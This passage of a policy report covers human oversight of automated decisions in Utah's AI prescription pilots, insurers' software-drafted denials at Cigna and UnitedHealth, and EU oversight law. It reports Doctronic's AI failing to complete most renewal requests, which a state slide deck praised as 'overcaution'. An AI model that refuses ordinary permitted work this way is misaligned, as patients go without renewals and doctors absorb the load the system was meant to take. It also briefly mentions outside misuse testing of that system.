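Under the plan attached to the agreement, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, instead describes 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. The per-class count seems to fit events better. In November, Tanner (2026) reported in *States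 split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner still authorised every request, although more than 2,300 had come in by the end of September. The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 advance reviews.

The plan lists what to measure at each stage, including how often the doctor and the software agree. It sets no minimum rate of agreement for starting the next stage. Under the plan, the pilot moves forward based on the number of patients.

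### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's pilot goes further in one respect, since the AI assesses a new complaint and chooses a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a service that evaluates a patient's symptoms without an in-person visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which carry less risk than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

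For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before Nolla issues it. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterward, so some patients may already be using the treatment when the doctor first sees the case. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla's two companies jointly responsible for meeting its terms. The agreement lasts 12 months from launch. Like Doctronic, Nolla must have the financial resources to run the service responsibly. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, a restriction that Doctronic's agreement lacked. Nolla must also report to the state, and auditors the Office has vetted can receive patient data, without names,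 to check the company's statistics.

### What a clean run of cases can show

Suppose the physician reviews Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

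The bound is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the results, so the true rate may be much lower. With no errors, the bound is about 3% after 100 cases and about 0.6% after 500. One error in the first 100 cases would raise the bound at that point to about 4.7%.

The same formula gives the chance that a product with a known fault rate gets through each stage without a single error.

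| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A hundred cases will almost certainly reveal a problem if a product gets 1 in 10 prescriptions wrong. They are much less likely to reveal an error rate of 1 in 100, and 500 cases are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

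That matters most for serious harm, which is usually much rarer than error. If one prescription in 2,000 seriously injured a patient, there would be a 78% chance that the first 500 contained no such case. The company could then issue 20,000 more and injure about ten people. Reviewers would need to examine about 6,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case. Some injuries also appear only weeks after a doctor has approved the prescription. For acne, the short drug list probably does more to prevent serious harm than the review stages do, because it limits how bad a mistake can be. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, so it doesn't offer the same protection.

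These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *s*, a clean run puts a limit on the errors the reviewer would notice, *ps*, and the bound on all errors becomes roughly

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{ns}.$$

If a doctor catches half of the errors, both bounds therefore double, to about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Automation bias could lower *s*, the share of errors the doctor catches, as correct cases accumulate and the formula seems to justify more confidence.

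Dividing by *s* also assumes that a reviewer's misses are random. A doctor who sees only the patient's photographs and answers will miss whatever those leave out, such as a poor kidney test result that the patient forgot to mention. For errors like that, *s* is close to zero, and a thousand more reviews of the same kind would hardly help. To catch them, someone has to check the patient's records or follow up with the patient.

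The bound also applies only to the software and patients that the doctors reviewed. Doctronic plans to update the software regularly and train the AI further on clinical results, so the version in use after the 1,250th patient may differ from the one that passed the early checks. Later patients may also be sicker or use drugs that were rare among the first cases.

Sampling is meant to catch such changes, but small samples catch them slowly. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and its doctors checked 5%, they would review 50. If they found no errors, the upper bound on that month's error rate would still be about 6%. If an update then doubled the error rate from 1% to 2%, the next month's sample would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. Doctors could use the same hours better by reviewing every blood-thinner renewal for longer and only a sample of vitamin renewals.

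### What Doctronic's pilot has found

The published figures are about Doctronic, whose pilot began nine months before Nolla's. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, citing company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's Medical Licensing Board, calls the system's "overcaution" a good thing. Overcaution is good for safety, but a patient whose request fails still needs a doctor, and sparing doctors that work was a main reason for the pilot.

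Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Practitioners authorised every request during this period, so the absence of adverse events reflects the AI and the doctor together and cannot show what the AI would have done to patients alone. Even if the AI had acted alone, fewer than 600 renewals without harm would be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 0.5%, or one patient in 200.

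The agreement figure is harder to interpret. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for a task without a definitive set of correct answers, but it counts a mistake made by both the AI and the doctor as a success, and a needless referral the same as a dangerous renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, does separate disagreements by severity. Doctronic's own analyses rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later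 stages.

Before the pilot, Doctronic offered the state a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the fact. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Tanner summarises the board's medical argument that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment, because a drug that suited a patient last year may not suit them now. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI,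 gives Tanner the example of a patient whose laboratory results should lead a doctor to adjust the medicine.

The state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), explaining the safeguards and promising to involve the board more, but it did not suspend the pilot. Zach Boyd, the state's director of AI policy, had told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) in March that the state was interested in renewals as a public health problem and as a way to use its medical workforce efficiently. Doctronic similarly argues in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, that patients who run out of medicine get sicker, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

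That last point is the best answer to the board. If many human renewals involve no fresh assessment, it is unfair to compare the AI with an ideal appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health record. It likewise weighs the value of records against what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. Still, a patient's usual clinic will often have her chart even if nobody sees her, while Doctronic began with a photograph, a prescription database and her own answers.

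The pilot is also poorly designed to settle the argument, because it compares the AI's decisions with those of doctors reviewing the same cases. To learn whether patients do better or worse with AI renewals than with ordinary ones, the state would have to follow similar patients under each system and compare their outcomes, including those of patients who went without medicine because they could not get an appointment.

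The state changed the pilot. Its slides list outside validation of the company's data, stronger requirements on health records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. In the slides, the state also asks the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. In October, the state approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care without human review, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that this round came with outside evaluators.

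The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose earlier guidance Doctronic had cited to support its proposal, called in December for closer oversight and clearer accountability for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions. Its recommendations are binding only where state boards adopt them (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*).

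Utah has meanwhile drafted a permanent law for its 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's definition of "meaningful review", which requires a licensed provider to judge each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count. Nor does approval by a clinician with too many cases or too little time, a problem that also arises when doctors sign insurers' denials in bulk. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a mitigation agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability. The draft would therefore still allow Nolla to move beyond its first 100 patients, but the later reviews and the weekly sample would not count as meaningful review.

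## Health insurers' denials drafted by software and signed by doctors

Utah's draft law does not count an overloaded clinician's approval as review, and health insurance shows why a legislator might want such a rule. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, but the rules rarely specify how closely the doctor must look. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

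### How Cigna's denials reached a doctor's signature

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, drew up a list of tests and treatments with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a bill arrives after treatment, software compares its codes with the list. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to medical directors, doctors it employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. The patient then received a letter, signed by the doctor, saying that the treatment was not "medically necessary".

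Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of the PxDx cases each had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At five minutes a claim, the time a proper check took at the refund desk, checking them would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years for one full-time doctor.

A 2014 company presentation helps explain the speed. Cigna was then paying every claim for a nervous system test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. According to former executives, the usual process, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, costs a few hundred dollars per denial. At that rate, the usual process would have cost Cigna more than the denials saved.

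ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* calls this a poor example, though it expresses little doubt that insurers refuse claims they should pay.

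Cigna (2023) replied that the press had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Patients have already had the treatment when a claim is denied. Their doctors can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not charge the patient for a refused test. Cigna also says its medical directors do review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, since the savings go to clients such as employers.

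Most of this is compatible with what ProPublica found. The 94% figure describes how the software handles matching claims, while the dispute is about how doctors handle the rest. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also insists that PxDx involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence, and in court it again denied that the word "algorithm" applies (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is certainly much simpler than a language model, but a doctor who sees only that two codes don't match knows equally little about the patient whichever kind of software found the mismatch.

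Cigna's published coverage rules give it a better argument. If a plan covers a vitamin D test only for patients with one of about 200 diagnoses, and the bill lists none of them, a doctor may have little left to judge. In that case the people who wrote the list made the decision, and the doctor's signature adds nothing to it. But the patient's file might contain a diagnosis that the bill left out, and Cigna told patients that a doctor had found their care unnecessary.

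Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors operated the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let part of the case continue. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News quotes him. At that stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a schedule that would have them arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can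 proceed as a class action. A parallel suit is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and the end of nursing home care

The suit against UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool used in its Medicare Advantage plans. Under Medicare Advantage, private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After a hospital stay, an elderly patient may need several weeks of daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, manages this care using nH Predict, which compares the patient with a database of about six million others. The tool estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home.

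The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let these estimates override the patients' own doctors. Citing the health news site STAT, the plaintiffs say that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had more flexibility in each case but would have had to offset long stays with shorter ones. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

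UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work directly with patients and facilities. They can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If a coordinator is unsure that care is still necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the case individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. The company says nH Predict helps families and staff plan for the patient's discharge.

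Even on this account, the prediction can affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies, although they make the final choice of date. Suppose the tool predicts 14 days for one patient and 25 for another who is equally ill. If the coordinator follows the estimates, the first patient faces a possible denial 11 days sooner. The doctor who signs the denial may judge the case honestly and never see the prediction, but the tool will have determined when the case was reviewed.

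A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the tool, so the increase alone cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

The documents that could separate these causes are now part of the lawsuit. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over its policies back to 2017, its analyses of nH Predict and its projections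 of savings from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. The court did not require the tool's source code or data. That seems sensible, because the code would show how nH Predict makes an estimate but not how the company treated employees who ignored one.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also make the unusual argument that members overpaid for their insurance because the premium included a kind of review they did not get. On that theory, a member can have a loss even if a careful doctor would also have refused the claim. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let it add this defence on 1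 September and asked both sides to propose new dates, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The previous timetable, in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to ask for class status and set the case to be ready for trial a year later, so a trial before 2028 now looks unlikely.

Humana, another large Medicare insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool. The plaintiffs write in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that they are challenging the process, not the denial of any individual claim. They, too, are still preparing their request for class status. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave them until 15 October to submit their expert reports on that request.

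### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", and the figure has spread widely. They base it on their belief that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. But patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials may be lower.

Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal marks a wrong denial and every failed one a correct denial, the share *e* of all denials that were wrong must lie in the range

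$$a\,r \le e \le 1 - a(1-r).$$

The lower end assumes that every unappealed denial was correct, and the upper end assumes that every one was wrong. Potter reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. With *a* = 0.12 and *r* = 0.8, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

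The reversal rate barely narrows down how many denials were wrong. If patients appeal 12% of denials and 80% of those appeals succeed, 1,000 denials lead to 120 appeals and 96 reversals. That could happen if 200 of the denials were wrong and 48% of those patients appealed, compared with 3% of the others. It could also happen if 800 were wrong and every patient was equally likely to appeal.

The complaint's own figures are even less informative. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which is consistent with almost any error rate. That figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. Potter's 12% is more relevant, though it covers requests for advance approval, not decisions to end a stay that has already begun.

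Reversals are also an imperfect sign of error. An appeal can succeed because the patient's doctor sent in a missing document, so the first refusal may have been reasonable given what the insurer had. An appeal can also fail when it should have succeeded, as van Terheyden's first one did. Even the lower end of the range is bad, because insurers reversed or had to reverse more than 300,000 refusals from a single year, and some of the patients had to wait for care.

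### What the rules require of the reviewer

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage in April 2023, effective 2024. Insurers must judge medical necessity on the patient's history, the recommendations of the patient's doctors and the clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses coverage on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In guidance from February 2024, CMS said that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone; the patient's condition must no longer meet the criteria for coverage.

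California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar ideas to state-regulated insurers. An AI system or other software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must not rely only on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. The law covers any "software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that code-matching is not AI.

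Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred companies that review care from using automated systems to make any part of an adverse decision. Arizona passed a law that, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement. Maryland adopted rules close to California's and added a reporting duty.

| Rule | What the human must do | What would show that it happened |
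|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Review denials using the patient's history, doctors' advice and clinical notes | No set time or caseload |
| California SB 1120 | Decide medical necessity after considering the individual patient | No set time or caseload, but regulators may inspect the software |
| Texas SB 815 | Make the adverse decision without any part of it coming from an automated system | No set time or caseload, but regulators may audit the software |
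| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each denial individually with independent judgement | No set time or caseload |
| Maryland HB 820 | Keep the software from replacing a provider's role in the decision | Insurers report whether they used software in denials |

A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would break most of these rules, but this would be hard to detect. Inspecting the software would show the list of diagnoses but not whether the doctor opened a file, and a report that an insurer used software would not show how long anyone spent checking the result. California already required insurers to make a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when ProPublica wrote about PxDx, which had by then been running for more than a decade. Another duty to review may not change much unless there is a way to prove that the review took place.

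State laws also leave large gaps. They generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans on coverage, as the dismissal of most of the legal claims against UnitedHealth suggests. They usually do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to process the claims.

### WISeR: paying reviewers from the savings

In January 2026 CMS began testing software-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval in advance. According to Potter, there were fewer than 400,000 requests for advance approval in traditional Medicare in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The six-year pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a limited set of treatments CMS considers prone to overuse or fraud,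 including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. It excludes emergency care and inpatient-only services.

One technology company in each state handles providers' requests for approval before treatment. Providers can skip the request, but they then face a review before Medicare pays the bill. Software can help sort and approve requests, but only an appropriately licensed clinician can refuse one. Providers may resubmit a refused request.

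The clinician's employer, however, earns a share of the spending its refusals prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. If the share were 10%, the company would earn $1,000 for refusing a $10,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. It would earn as much from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one, unless a resubmission or appeal reversed the decision. A company paid a flat fee per request would have no such motive to refuse, though it would still gain by reviewing quickly.

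Cigna says its clients keep the savings and its doctors have no reason to refuse, but Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had undoubtedly saved billions of dollars and improved the company's results. An insurer that lowers its clients' costs can win more clients, even if no doctor earns a bonus. The monthly scorecards also gave doctors a reason to work fast, and signing the denials PxDx drafted was the fastest way to finish.

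Savings are a poor measure of whether WISeR works, because Medicare saves money whether a company prevents useless surgery or surgery that a patient needed. To tell the two apart, CMS would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals and follow the patients afterwards.

### Whether a signature makes the decision human

Insurers rely heavily on the doctor's signature on each refusal. The signature matters legally because it identifies someone who could lose their licence, but it doesn't show whether the doctor decided anything. A reasonable test is whether something the doctor knew or noticed could have changed the outcome.

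PxDx, as former employees describe it, fails this test. The doctors had no information beyond the software's result, so they could not correct it. Removing them would have changed little besides the name on the letter. One former doctor called the work "very frustrating". All of them could presumably have refused to sign, but it is still hard to see them as fully in control. The arrangement fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone well, because the executives who chose the list and approved the process had more influence over each refusal than the doctor whose name the patient saw.

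UnitedHealth's medical directors would pass if they work as the company says, because they read the patient's clinical information and can extend coverage. They would be closer to failing if the plaintiffs are right about the pressure to match predictions, since a reviewer with the whole file and plenty of time may still lack real authority to disagree. Laboratory studies (discussed with the European law on oversight) suggest that reviewers defer to software even without such pressure. European data protection law can treat a score as the decision itself if people rely on it heavily enough.

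A regulator would learn more from the planted-error test described for the refund desk than from the rate at which doctors disagree with the software. The planted cases could be denials that a panel of independent doctors had already found wrong.

### Four ways to make review count

Limits on workload address the problem most directly. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of nearly 80 doctors over the two months. A regulator can check caseloads from payroll and claims records without reading the files. But a fixed minimum time per case would waste time on simple coding mistakes and allow too little for a frail patient with four illnesses. A better rule would cap the number of refusals a doctor may sign in a day, with different caps for different kinds of care. A cap still wouldn't ensure careful review, because a doctor can leave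 a file open for five minutes without reading it.

If reasons were logged, the doctor would have to name the fact in the patient's record that justifies the refusal, and the system would record which documents the doctor opened. Patients would have something specific to contest, and van Terheyden's doctor could have pointed out the circular reasoning in his case straight away. But the written reason has lost some of its value as evidence, because a language model can produce a convincing one for each patient in seconds. The access record is harder to fake, and it can prove that a doctor did not open a file, which would have been enough to expose PxDx.

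Regulators can also audit reversals. If the same test or facility keeps appearing among successful appeals, they could require the insurer to reopen similar refusals for patients who never complained. This takes little work because the appeals have already identified the errors, but it misses any type of case that patients seldom appeal. A random sample of all refusals would include those cases too. By examining 400 of them, independent doctors could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, which is far narrower than a range from 10% to 98%.

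The last option is to let software approve claims but never refuse them. Mistakes would cost the insurer money, or sometimes lead to needless treatment, but no patient would lose coverage because of the software alone. California and Texas have broadly chosen this approach. Doctronic's prescription software in Utah works similarly, since it can either renew a prescription or send the patient to a doctor.

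Yet the rule also describes PxDx as Cigna presents it, with software paying the matching claims automatically and a doctor handling the rest. The rule works only if there is a consequence when the doctor doesn't really examine the case. One possibility is that the insurer owes the money unless it can produce, by a deadline, a record that a doctor examined the case individually. Insurers would then probably pay for more cheap tests, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014, because a proper refusal would cost more than the claim. They would have a stronger reason to examine requests to extend a nursing facility stay by several weeks, because the sums are large enough to justify paying for a doctor's time.

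## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight, and tests of whether it works

Most American rules on insurers' denials require a doctor's decision but don't say how to prove that a doctor made it. European Union law is meant to be more specific. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone, so courts have had to work out when a person's involvement counts. The AI Act of 2024 will require developers and deployers of some systems to make human oversight possible, but not before December 2027. Both laws rest on the assumption that a person with the right powers will notice when a system is wrong, which experiments on reviewers only partly support.

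### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

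The word "solely" seems to allow an easy defence in which a person approves each result and the company then argues that the person decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on a version of this. It calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

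The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacks the information.

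Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. The German court seriously doubted that German law supplied a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

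A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving another company to issue the refusal. But the ruling depends on how the lender behaves. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that refusals were nearly automatic. The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear whether a score that decides 70% of cases would qualify.

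A court can count refusals from records, without guessing what a bank clerk was thinking. For the insurers' denials, it would check how often a mismatch in the software ended in refusal, instead of relying on the doctor's signature. But this test has the same weakness as overruling rates at the refund desk, because a high rate of agreement may only mean that the score is usually right.

### What the AI Act will require

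The AI Act's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these uses. The second group is AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment before sale. The refund desk belongs to neither group. A developer can conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons before selling the system.

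Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it
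- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If national or EU lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest.

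Overriding or stopping a system depends on someone noticing the problem in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier that gives its output to a person. An agent, by contrast, may have finished ten steps before anyone looks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers when it uses such a system on them, and tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or assists a decision about them. Compensation for harm comes from other laws, including the EU's rules on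 product liability.

The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify some for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer decides how many people to hire for this work. An employer could follow every instruction and still give one recruiter 2,000 applications a day. A court might read "necessary support" to include enough time, but the text sets no maximum caseload. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that proving oversight takes more than an organisational chart. It looks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's powers, the events that should trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

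Deployers can also take on the developer's duties. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original developer must then help with documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception gives developers of general models a reason to prohibit such changes in their terms.

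These duties were to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
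| AI safety components in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if older |

Under the exemption for older systems, a developer that lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This gives developers a reason to release early and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would make oversight easier.

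The Omnibus also weakened a general duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made without any human involvement, so having an official approve the algorithm's output without reviewing it can be enough to comply. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that officials can override the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

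Green argues that people are bad at all three. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended release, which increased the number of people detained. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Police in London could reject matches from a live facial recognition system, but they judged the matches correct at three times the true rate.

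The evidence on judges and police seems to point in opposite directions, since the judges overrode too much and the police too little. But both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad. Suppose a system gives the right answer in a share *q* of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer catches a share *s* of its errors but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct answers. Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

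$$(1-q)\,s > q\,f.$$

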